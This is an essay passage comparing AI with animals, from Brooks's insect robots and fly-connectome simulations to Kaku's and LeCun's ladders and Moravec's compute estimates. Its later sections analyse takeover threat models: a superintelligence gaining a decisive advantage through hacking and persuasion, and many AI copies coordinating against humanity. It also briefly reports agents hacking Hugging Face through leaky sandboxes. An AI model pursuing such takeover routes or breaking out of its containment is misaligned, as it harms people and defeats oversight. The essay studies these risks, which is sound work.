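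The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds, it picked a random direction and combined that with the pushes from nearby objects. The result replaced the bottom layer's instruction to the motors, but the stopping reflex still worked.

The third, exploring layer used the sonars to find a distant place and set a heading towards it, which replaced the random direction from the wandering layer. Allen still had to combine this heading with the pushes, so it often swerved off course. The exploring layer tracked the movement of the wheels to work out how far Allen had strayed, then corrected the heading.

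None of these layers contained a map of the room, and no central program chose between them. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture because each new layer takes over some of the work of the layers below while leaving them in place. If the exploring layer failed, Allen would go back to wandering.

The project had begun in January 1985, and *MIT Mobile Robots* (Flynn and Brooks, 1987) reported four working robots by November 1987. A robot called Herbert roamed the laboratory's offices collecting empty soda cans. It had 15 simple behaviours and kept no information for longer than two seconds. Genghis, a later robot, had six legs and could walk over rough ground and follow a person.

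It is hard to say whether the group reached insect level within two years, because "insect level" doesn't specify a species, task or test. Allen could certainly do some of what Karim imagines a robot as clever as a beetle doing.

### Kirsh's reply

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), published in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's paper. He agreed that a machine could do a startling amount without thinking. He imagined an insect that feeds on sugar and lives among slow but wily predators. It needs a few behaviours, such as feeding, running away and stopping short, and a circuit that switches to the right one at the right moment. An observer would think it was choosing between goals, although it never predicts the results of its actions.

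Kirsh thought people often act this way too. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle can usually see whether a piece fits and never has to plan ahead, because a correct move can't cause trouble later.

But Kirsh doubted that human life is mostly like a jigsaw. Someone making tea for guests has to work out how many cups are needed before pouring, and nothing in the kitchen shows how many people are in the parlour. He listed other activities where the senses don't supply enough information: predicting what someone else will do, taking precautions against a distant danger, following advice, and solving problems such as how much paper will wrap a parcel. He argued that all of them require concepts. Someone who has the concept "red", for example, understands that apples and paint can both be red, and can wonder whether something else is.

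According to Kirsh, concepts help with perception, learning and control. A robot that retraces its steps has to recognise from behind an object it first saw from the front, which is difficult if it stores only what its sensors registered. A robot that picks up Coke cans by looking for a red streak will have to learn from scratch how to pick up a coffee cup, unless it can represent what cans and cups have in common. And a household robot that makes a midnight snack must weigh taste, diet and appearance against each other, whereas robots built to Brooks's designs act on whichever urge is strongest.

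Kirsh concluded that copying an insect's wandering and obstacle avoidance didn't prove that the same method would lead to higher abilities. He objected to treating early success with insects as evidence about people, but wrote that "nothing but good" could come of finding out how far the research would go.

The jigsaw and tea examples show that some tasks need information that isn't in view. They don't show that a machine must have concepts to use that information, since a simple memory might be enough for counting guests. Kirsh's advice example seems stronger, because a person can give advice about almost anything, and no designer could prepare a separate circuit for each case.

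### What became of the two positions

Brooks soon softened his position, reporting in *New Approaches to Robotics* that robots of this kind now used representations, plans, goals and learning, though not in the traditional centralised way. In the 1990s he moved straight from insect-like robots to a humanoid called Cog, which he and his colleagues hoped would pick up common sense by interacting with the world. Work on Cog had ended by 2003, and the robot came nowhere near human-level intelligence. Brooks had more success with simpler machines. He co-founded iRobot, whose Roomba vacuum cleaners bump around furniture in millions of homes.

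Language models then reached reasoning without passing through an insect stage. They learned mostly from text, and models that have never moved through physical space have proved theorems that no mathematician could. Brooks's evolutionary argument was wrong as a forecast of the order in which engineers would succeed. Turing had made a similar mistake. Brooks notes that Turing, writing in 1948, thought the learning of languages seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

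A defender of Brooks could reply that language models took a short cut, because they learned from text written by people with bodies and so gained the results of 3.5 billion years of evolution without repeating it. This is probably true, and it may help explain why models that can prove theorems have trouble counting coffee mugs. But the short cut worked, so a builder doesn't have to start with insects.

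Kirsh was right that success with insects need not lead to humans. It is less clear whether he was right that advanced robots would need symbolic representations, since nobody wrote symbols into large language models (LLMs). He had allowed for this by suggesting that a system might have concepts even if we could not readily identify anything inside it as a symbol. Brooks has since said that "Miraculously LLMs seem to be able to infer a representation of some sort" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

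The objection that has held up best came from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni. In *Intelligence without Robots*, his reply to Brooks, he agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments but denied that the agents had to be robots. He suggested agents that work in operating systems and databases, as today's AI agents do, partly because experiments there would be cheaper and easier to run.

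Brooks has long used the terms "situated" and "embodied" to describe machines. A machine is situated if it responds to its immediate surroundings rather than to an abstract description of them. It is embodied if it has a body that acts on the world and feels the effects. Allen was both situated and embodied. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) describes a robot face that holds a conversation and reacts to how the other person talks and moves as situated but not really embodied. A software agent is arguably situated too, since it reacts to whatever it finds on a web page or a server, but it has no body.

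Robots still have difficulty moving through cluttered, uneven spaces, which a three-year-old can do and a beetle can do at its own scale. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that no laboratory had demonstrated a household robot that could get around a cluttered home and handle even a single step. He excluded small four-legged robots, which he considers unsafe around children.

### The behaviour of one insect

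Karim uses "insect-level" to mean the behaviour of a single insect. This is the most demanding of the three meanings, because insects can do more than one might expect from Allen's three layers.

*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, a 2024 paper by Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues, describes an experiment with a puzzle box. A bee had to push one tab out of the way before it could push a second and reach some sugar. The first push earned nothing, and bees left alone with the box failed to open it. The researchers could train demonstrator bees only by adding a temporary reward for the first push. But a third of the untrained bees paired with a demonstrator learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first push.

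This is a problem for Kirsh, who said that learning by imitation comes naturally to creatures with concepts and was certain that praying mantises have none. Perhaps bumblebees have something like simple concepts. Or a bee may learn only that the first tab is worth visiting, because another bee spends time there, and then find out for itself what to do.

Engineers have matched some individual insect skills. Many ants find their way home by tracking how far and in which direction they have walked, and by recognising views they have seen before. *Visual route following for tiny autonomous robots* (Tom van Dijk, Guido de Croon and colleagues, 2024) describes a 56-gram drone that used the same combination. It stored occasional snapshots of its surroundings on the way out. On the way back, it measured its own movement from one snapshot to the next and used each snapshot to correct the accumulated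 error. It could retrace a route of up to 100 metres with only 0.65 kilobytes of memory.

Nobody has built a machine with all of a bumblebee's skills. A bumblebee flies, lands on moving flowers, learns which ones have food, finds its nest again and feeds itself, all with a brain about the size of a poppy seed. The drone follows a route and needs a person to charge it. A language model could immediately describe how to solve the puzzle box, but it would need a body and a lot of extra engineering to push the tabs. So even the claim that AI has passed insect level is true of some insect behaviours and false of others.

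### The size and wiring of an insect's brain

"Insect-level" can also mean that a machine has as many parts as an insect's brain, or the same parts connected in the same way. Researchers now have the fruit fly's connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. It covers both the brain and the nerve cord, which does roughly the job of our spinal cord.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) turned one female fly's connectome into a simulation with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts. Signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses, and it drifts back to rest when they stop. If it passes −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The researchers took all these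 values from an earlier model and did not train the simulation.

They then connected the simulation to a virtual fly's body and let it search for smell sources behind walls. Twenty virtual flies, which differed only in starting conditions and random input, each had 32 sources to find across nine arenas.

| Version of the fly | Share of smell sources reached |
|---|---|
| Wiring as measured | 95% |
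| Connections shuffled | 18% |
| Learning centre removed | 11% |
| Random walk at the same speed | 7% |

The most informative version is the shuffled one, in which each neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections, but they lead to different partners. It matches the original fly brain on any measure of size, yet it usually fails. Calling a machine insect-level because it has as many neurons as an insect therefore gives very little information about what it can do. Greater size is just as poor a guide. Brooks says a large language model has hundreds of billions of adjustable weights, thousands of times the number of connections in the simulated fly, but they don't enable the model to walk round a wall.

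Minnick and colleagues also recorded the signals to the legs and played them back with the senses switched off, starting the fly at a slightly different angle. The fly reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when it could sense where it was going. This result fits Brooks's view that behaviour depends on constant contact with the world.

The virtual fly could also learn to associate a smell with punishment, but only after the researchers cut one class of synapse to 15% of its measured strength. Before that change, they paired a smell with a signal standing in for punishment and let certain synapses weaken in response. All 20 flies stopped approaching the source of the smell, but they also avoided it if they had received the punishment signal without the smell, so they hadn't learned to connect the two. In the simulation, 68% of the neurons in the relevant layer responded to a smell, compared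 with 5% to 10% in a real fly, and most kept firing when there was no smell.

The wiring supplies only the decision to approach or avoid a smell. The researchers wrote the rule that turns the body towards or away from it, and the stepping pattern comes from the virtual body. The model also leaves out electrical connections between neurons and the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave, so it is not a copy of a fly. The researchers also tested 15 pathways without the virtual body, all with functions biologists already know, and only seven met the standard they had set in advance.

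Others have made bolder claims. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had emulated a complete fruit fly brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, in a simulated body. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that the brain model came from a 2024 paper and that Eon hadn't yet released the new part, the link to the body. In September, many videos of virtual flies playing computer games appeared on social media. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault replied, "We have not uploaded flies". In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find didn't cover the whole path from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained heavily on one music track, couldn't play any other, and made little use of what it saw.

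Training can make almost any wiring look capable. Minnick and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body and trained the link between them to imitate real flies. The body walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs. So anyone who hears that a simulated insect brain can do something should ask how much of the skill came from the wiring and how much from training.

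### The behaviour of a colony

The third meaning is the behaviour of a whole colony. According to How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, this appealed to Brooks's generation of roboticists because ant colonies change and adapt to their surroundings in ways that look intelligent, even though nobody thought a single ant was intelligent.

Tabea Dreyer, Ofer Feinerman and colleagues compared ants with people in *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (2024). Both had to move a T-shaped object through two narrow openings. The ants worked alone or in groups of about seven or about 80, and the people worked alone or in groups of up to 26. Single people did much better than single ants. But large groups of ants did better than single ants, while groups of people who weren't allowed to speak or gesture did no better than individuals, and in some cases the ants beat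 them. In this narrow sense, a colony of ants can be above human level, though the people it beat weren't allowed to talk, which is how people normally combine their abilities.

Robots have matched some of this cooperation. In *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (2014), Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal had 1,024 coin-sized robots arrange themselves into shapes such as a star and the letter K. Each robot could communicate only with its neighbors, and none could see the whole shape. Forming a shape took about 12 hours. A real colony also finds its own food, repairs its nest, raises new workers and fights off intruders, often for years, and no robot swarm comes close to doing all that without people to look after it.

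Even if each machine is simple, a colony of them may not be. Karim's beetle-like robot may be as limited as he thinks, but he has described only one. If Ruth asks about ten thousand of them that can signal to each other, he would need evidence about the group, which tests of a single robot would not provide.

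## Testing claims that rank AI among the animals

Karim's beetle is also the first step in a popular argument that the danger from AI is a long way off. Its proponents place today's AI at the level of some animal, say that danger begins at the level of a cleverer one, and conclude that we have decades before we need to worry. The physicist and science writer Michio Kaku has the best-known version. The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes a related comparison with a house cat.

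### Kaku's ladder

In an interview in early 2018, Kaku said that robots would become as smart as a mouse, then a rat, a cat, a dog and a monkey. He said that by that point, near the end of the century, they might be dangerous and even replace humans. Creighton also reports in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist* that Kaku wasn't worried about superintelligent, Terminator-style robots because they were a hundred years away.

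Kaku has kept to this view while language models have changed a great deal. In August 2023, he called chatbots "glorified tape recorders" that splice together pieces of human writing, according to Observer's *A.I. Today Is a ‘Glorified Tape Recorder,’ Says Theoretical Physicist Michio Kaku* (2023). The Official Website of Dr. Michio Kaku (2026) introduces a December 2025 television interview with the line that AI is "equal parts threat and opportunity". In May 2026, he repeated his comparison with animals on the podcast The Diary of a CEO. According to *World-Renowned Physicist*, a written summary of the episode, he puts current robots at insect level because they can't plan or handle new situations. He expects them to reach the level of a mouse, then a rabbit, a cat or dog, and finally a monkey over several decades. He thinks AI becomes potentially dangerous at monkey level, because it can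 then think for itself and may have its own agenda.

The monkey is an odd threshold for danger. Monkeys think for themselves and have their own goals, but they have never come close to taking over the world. Humans are a danger to monkeys mainly because we have language, technology and large-scale cooperation. A machine might acquire some of these while still lacking abilities that monkeys have, such as climbing trees.

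Kaku's own example of an immediate danger doesn't fit the ladder either. In 2018 he said that the only one was "automatic killing machines", meaning drones that recognise the human form and have permission to shoot. One might malfunction and keep shooting regardless of its instructions, which would take far less intelligence than a monkey has. Kaku could reply that the ladder is only about robots taking over, which a faulty drone wouldn't do. That is fair, but then we can't use the ladder to judge how dangerous AI is in general.

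In the 2026 interview, Kaku put robots at insect level, not AI in general. He also described AI agents that carry out multi-step plans over hours. Anyone who concludes that "AI is at insect level" has replaced "robots" with "AI".

### LeCun's cat

On 5 February 2023, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, posted that AI would have to reach cat level and dog level before human level, and added, "We are nowhere near that." Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* (2024) reproduces the post. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote that we need to learn how to control AI much smarter than us. LeCun replied that nobody yet had even "the beginning of a hint of a design" for anything smarter than a cat.

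Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research* quotes that reply and summarises an interview with the Wall Street Journal, which Mind Matters dates to 11 October 2024. In the interview, LeCun listed four things that cats have and AI lacked: a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, the ability to plan and some ability to reason. The list is much more useful than the overall comparison with cats because we can check each item separately. By late 2026 it would be hard to deny that the leading models can do some reasoning and planning. The case that AI still lacks something cats have is much stronger for memory and understanding of the physical world.

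LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. In a 2026 BBC interview, he said that no robot understands the physical world as well as a rat does. According to DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente”*, he also acknowledged that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, but said that they only solve well-defined, predictable problems.

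LeCun's example was a pen standing on its tip. Even a small child knows that it will fall if you let go, but nobody can say in which direction. He says a language model would try to give a single answer, which would probably be wrong. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), builds an abstract description of a situation and leaves out details that nobody could predict. The example seems stronger against a program that has to predict every pixel of a video than against a language model, which can write that the pen might fall in any direction.

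At Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026, LeCun cited these limits when he questioned whether language models could endanger humanity at all, since they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026)). But his argument applies only to language models, and he is working on a different technology. In June he said that AMI's approach might produce systems that plan, reason and perhaps go "all the way to human intelligence", though not next year, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). If he succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be a reason to worry less about AI. He may be right about those limits, but he also has a commercial interest in them, having raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative.

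In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable", according to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do, and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed".

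He may well be right about the sandboxes, but his argument is about containment and is irrelevant to the comparison with cats. A cat couldn't hack a company even if it were poorly contained. If the agents were only following instructions, a machine can do this kind of damage without the independent agenda that Kaku associates with the monkey.

### Converting brains into computing power

Kaku and LeCun rank machines by impression. The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, tried to rank them by estimating the computing power needed to copy what a nervous system does.

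Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and engineers had written programs that did a similar job. In Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, the calculation goes as follows. The retina sends the brain about a million signals at a time, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. It does this about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the retina is worth

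1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it is worth

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100,000,000 MIPS

or 100 trillion instructions per second.

The first half of the calculation compares two things that do roughly the same job. The second half assumes that the rest of the brain does as much useful computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, which nobody had shown. Seven years earlier, *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) used a smaller multiplier. It gives the same figure for the retina but only ten trillion operations per second for the brain, a tenth of the later estimate. A later version of the calculation, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Early retirement*, uses weight instead of volume and multiplies by 75,000.

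The figures for insects are just as imprecise. If 100 million MIPS can match 100 billion neurons, each neuron is equivalent to a thousandth of a MIPS, and an insect with 100,000 neurons is equivalent to 100 MIPS. But Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, puts "insect brainpower" at 1 MIPS. Moravec meant the figure per neuron to apply to large groups of neurons, so it may not suit an insect. Still, a 1 MIPS computer could match an insect or have only a hundredth of its power, depending on which figure we use.

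Moravec thought chess supported his estimate of the human brain's computing power. The chips in Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency independently, so if Deep Blue had needed only a tenth as much power, one three-hundredth might have seemed plausible too.

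The calculation did well as a forecast about hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary power in the 2020s, and graphics cards for computer games reached roughly 100 trillion operations per second early in that decade. By Moravec's estimate of about 50,000 MIPS for a rat's brain, one of these cards has about the computing power of 2,000 rats. Yet LeCun can still reasonably say that no robot understands the physical world as well as a rat does.

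The card can do that many operations whether it is drawing a dragon or predicting the weather, but its abilities depend on the program and, for a modern AI, also on the training. Most of a brain's power, by contrast, is tied to particular jobs. Moravec rates the human brain at 100 million MIPS, but he estimates that a person doing general calculation manages less than a millionth of a MIPS, or under one instruction per second. In the fruit fly simulation, shuffling the connections ruined performance without removing any neurons, so performance depended on more than size.

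Too little computing power can still rule out an ability. Moravec notes that most AI programs between 1960 and 1990 ran on about 1 MIPS. If it takes 1,000 MIPS to do the retina's work, no program on those machines could have kept up with a human eye, however well it was written. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec called it "preposterous" to suppose that computers already had enough power for sensing and lacked only the right ideas. He found that idea more plausible for reasoning, which involves much less raw data.

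Later estimates use the same basic method. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared several ways to estimate how much computing power the brain's work would take. He thought 10^15 operations per second, ten times Moravec's figure, would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at its tasks. This assumed the right software, which he said might be very hard to create. That same year, his colleague Ajeya Cotra used brain-based figures to forecast when someone could afford to train a model capable of transforming the economy. Such a forecast also requires an estimate of how much computing it takes to train the model, which is even harder to infer from the brain.

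### Do abilities arrive in evolutionary order?

The ladder also depends on machines acquiring abilities in the order evolution produced them. If they don't, a machine could be worse than a mouse at running through grass and better than any human at something dangerous.

Moravec held a version of this assumption. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange with critics, he wrote that Newell, Simon and McCarthy had made a "giant mistake" in thinking they could achieve full intelligence by copying only the conscious surface of human thought. He wanted robots to develop from the bottom up, as our own brains had, and his 1991 timetable set out the stages.

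| Period | What robots would learn to do | Comparable animal |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Get around, find objects and handle them | Reptile |
| 2010–2020 | Adjust their behaviour after reward or punishment | Small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Simulate a task before doing it | Monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Reason about what they simulate | Human |

Robots are far behind the schedule Moravec predicted. He expected the first generation to climb stairs, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals, but in January 2026 Brooks was still waiting for a household robot that could manage a cluttered home.

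However, Moravec thought that an AI industry separate from robotics would keep improving its reasoning programs, which would be "quite superhuman" by the 2030s. In his timetable, machines that reason better than people could exist at about the same time as robots no smarter than monkeys, a combination that doesn't fit on Kaku's ladder.

Moravec had good evidence for separating reasoning from perceiving and acting. By 1965, computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems about as well as first-year university students. When researchers attached cameras and robot arms to computers in the early 1970s, the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Moravec concluded that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting, although people find it harder. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

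Like Brooks, he explained it by evolution. Seeing and moving are very old skills, and large parts of the brain do both extremely well. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it. We didn't notice this because, until recently, we had nothing to compare ourselves with.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox can predict which problems will be easy for AI. He thinks it describes which problems researchers find worth working on. His view has some merit, because nobody writes papers about tasks that are easy for both people and computers, so surprising cases get most of the attention. Evolutionary age is also an unreliable guide, since recognising faces is a very old skill and software is now excellent at it. The order in which AI masters skills probably depends more on whether engineers have plenty of training data and a quick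 way to check the answers, as they do in mathematics.

The strongest evidence against the ladder is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 160 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after finding it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but by Alpöge's account Claude was far ahead by the end, and Claude had not first learned animal skills such as catching a mouse.

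Four days later, Kelly and colleagues published the results of *Humanity's First Exam*, which show the other side of the paradox. The five best models scored 100% on its easy questions when one correct answer in four tries was enough, so they nearly always had the ability to answer. But when they had to be right every time, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%.

Each family in the exam has four versions of a question, and a model answers each version four times, so it must get all 16 answers right to pass the family. If a model were right 97% of the time, roughly as these were on single tries, and its mistakes were spread at random, it would pass only about 61% of families (0.97^16 ≈ 0.61). The models actually passed 85.8% on average, so their mistakes must be concentrated in particular families. Seeing was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, and extra time to reason helped much less with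 images than with text. The gap between reasoning and perceiving that Moravec described 35 years earlier has narrowed but not closed.

These results don't place the models at any level on a scale from insect to human intelligence. One exam question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Several companies' models answered it incorrectly, but a cat couldn't attempt it at all.

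### What the comparison gets right

Kaku and LeCun point to real weaknesses, most clearly in physical skill. In the 2026 podcast, Kaku discussed a humanoid robot that sorted packages for hours and recharged itself, but said that no robot could go to a supermarket and buy eggs. If a plan to take over the world required machines to mine metal, repair power lines and defend buildings, this weakness would be a serious obstacle, and progress in mathematics would be little help in predicting when it might disappear.

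Animals also learn from much less data than language models do. A kitten becomes a competent hunter in months. But as Moravec noted in 1998, every animal has to learn for itself, whereas engineers can train one machine slowly and expensively and then copy what it has learned into as many others as they like. Slow learning therefore matters most when a machine faces something new and has no time to train.

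Unreliability is the third weakness. It matters little to an attacker who can keep trying, but a machine that is right 97% of the time would be a poor choice to run a secret operation that one mistake would expose.

To test the claim that AI can't destroy us because it is dumber than a cat, we can ask what AI does worse than a cat and whether the feared harm depends on that. If the answer is physical movement, the claim is a good objection to the fear that machines could keep power stations running after the people have gone, because something would have to climb the ladders and replace the cables. It doesn't address the fear that an AI could break into the power stations' computers, since that requires no physical agility.

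## Finding the ability a threat argument needs

Four well-known arguments that AI could do enormous harm depend on quite different abilities, so good evidence about one ability may have little bearing on the others.

### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good sketched this argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hardest part might be building a machine with the "latent intelligence of a small lizard", since evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, and humans accounted for only a million of them. Once engineers had built that machine, he thought, they could build one with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the cost, and then one with that of a baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical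 one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

The lizard is on the bottom rung of a ladder rather like Kaku's, but in Good's version nothing dramatic happens until the machine can design machines. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), makes that step explicit:

1. People build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
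2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine can design a better machine than people can.
3. The better machine designs one that is better still, and so on.
4. Machine intelligence rises explosively and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good opens his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early, though he added the condition that it be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. His argument becomes a threat claim only if we doubt that the machine would meet that condition.

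The machine in step 1 surpasses people at everything, but step 2 uses only its skill at designing machines. A machine with that skill would do just as well even if it wrote bad poetry and couldn't count coffee mugs. Being human-level overall would not be enough. Muehlhauser and Salamon start their version of the explosion from "human-level AI", but most people have no idea how to design an AI, so a machine that only matched an average adult couldn't carry out step 2. It would have to at least match the people who design AI now, who are specialists working in large, well-funded teams.

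In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad finds a similar gap in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers claimed that any gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in skill at designing intelligent machines. His evidence was that a fairly small advantage in design ability over an average human let Turing produce a computer rather than "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer.

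Thorstad's main objection, however, is to the speed of the explosion. He sets out a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort each further unit of improvement takes. Bostrom supposes that the machine contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so every improvement makes the next one easier. Suppose the machine begins by contributing as much as its human designers (I = 1), and that the humans alone would have doubled its intelligence every 18 months. After t months, its intelligence is then

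I = 1 / (2^(1 − t/18) − 1)

It doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18. No real machine could do that, so the model must break down before then.

The result depends almost entirely on what we assume about recalcitrance. The table shows the result when we change only that assumption.

| Effort needed for each further improvement | Intelligence after 18 months | After five years |
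|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (1/I) | Infinite | The model has broken down |
| Stays the same | 3 times the start | 19 times |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence (I) | 2.1 times the start | 4.3 times |

Bostrom supported the first row by pointing to Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which he believed had required roughly constant effort. Thorstad cites economists who found instead that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that chipmakers kept up the pace only by using far more money and labour.

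He thinks most research gets harder over time, like fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s, less than one. A single bottleneck can also stall progress. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of a process, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Physical and financial limits matter too, since the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms wide and new chip factories cost billions.

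Thorstad also doubts that intelligence keeps pace with hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in players' ratings. He therefore argues that the claim that intelligence will explode is extraordinary, and that its supporters haven't provided the extraordinary evidence it requires.

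The chess example is weaker than it looks. In the Elo system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as many game points. A program that gains 400 rating points every decade therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every decade. This growth is linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Thorstad is right that anyone predicting an explosion in intelligence should say how they measure it, but his own argument also depends on a choice of scale.

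A more important reply is that research effort could grow along with the difficulty. Moore's law continued through that eighteenfold fall because effort rose, and effort would be much easier to increase if machines supplied it. The researcher Carl Shulman says in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that software costs nothing to copy, so whoever has the hardware can run more copies of an AI or train a larger one. Training a human researcher, by contrast, takes more than twenty years. Thorstad acknowledges that some of the models used to predict an explosion already include falling research productivity.

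He also concedes that diminishing returns may not be much of an obstacle to research that goes only a "hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. This matters for threat claims because his objections are persuasive against a machine that becomes a thousand times more intelligent in 18 months, but much less so against one that becomes somewhat better than the best human teams at a few dangerous things over several years.

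### Dominance through superior intelligence

Bostrom's argument for existential risk continues from the intelligence explosion. One project builds a superintelligence well before anyone else. The machine uses "cognitive superpowers", such as strategy, hacking, persuasion and the invention of weapons, to gain a decisive advantage over everyone. It then forms a "singleton", a single agency that makes the decisions for the whole world. High intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so the machine may have goals that conflict with human survival.

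Good had imagined something similar in 1962, with some approval. If America and Russia each built one of these machines, he expected the two to meet, perhaps by satellite, and decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government.

This argument requires a machine that is strategically superior to human institutions, which is the kind Ruth pictures. It has to predict how governments, armies and companies will respond to it, acquire resources without alarming them, and win if they resist. Human-level planning would not be enough, because each of these institutions already employs thousands of human planners. The machine could still fall short of superintelligence. It could be mediocre at biology or jokes if it could find people or other machines to make up for its weaknesses.

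Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, makes a simpler case with what he calls the gorilla problem. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he notes that the ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and that gorillas now survive only as long as we allow it. Gorillas are much stronger than people, and hardly anyone wants to harm them. They are in danger mainly because we want their forests for other things.

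The comparison with gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that doesn't hate it, but not how much more intelligent the other side has to be. Gorillas were also never able to inspect humans while we were evolving, or to decide how much of the forest to let us use.

Rats are a difficult case for the view that intelligence is enough to exterminate a rival. We are far more intelligent than rats and have been trying to get rid of them for centuries, yet they thrive in our cities. But they don't control those cities, and if people ended up living permanently like rats in a world run by machines, that would still be an existential catastrophe.

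The speed of improvement also matters. Thorstad argues that slow improvement would make it harder for one machine to take over, because rival projects would have time to catch up and everyone else would have time to react. This does not show that people would stay in control, so a supporter of Thorstad's argument would still have to explain why several powerful machines would be safer for us than one.

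### Weight of numbers

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that machines could win a conflict with humanity even if none ever became much cleverer than a skilled professional, because there could be so many of them.

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. Training it takes vastly more computing power than running it, so its owner can use the same computers to run an enormous number of copies. The copies earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, all of which allows more copies to run. If they then coordinated against us, we would face an opponent with human skills and a population comparable to our own. Karnofsky assumes they would want to do this and asks whether they could succeed.

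His figures come from Cotra's 2020 report. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this is roughly 317 million years of work, or about 300 million copies each working for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

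The arithmetic is correct, but the answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

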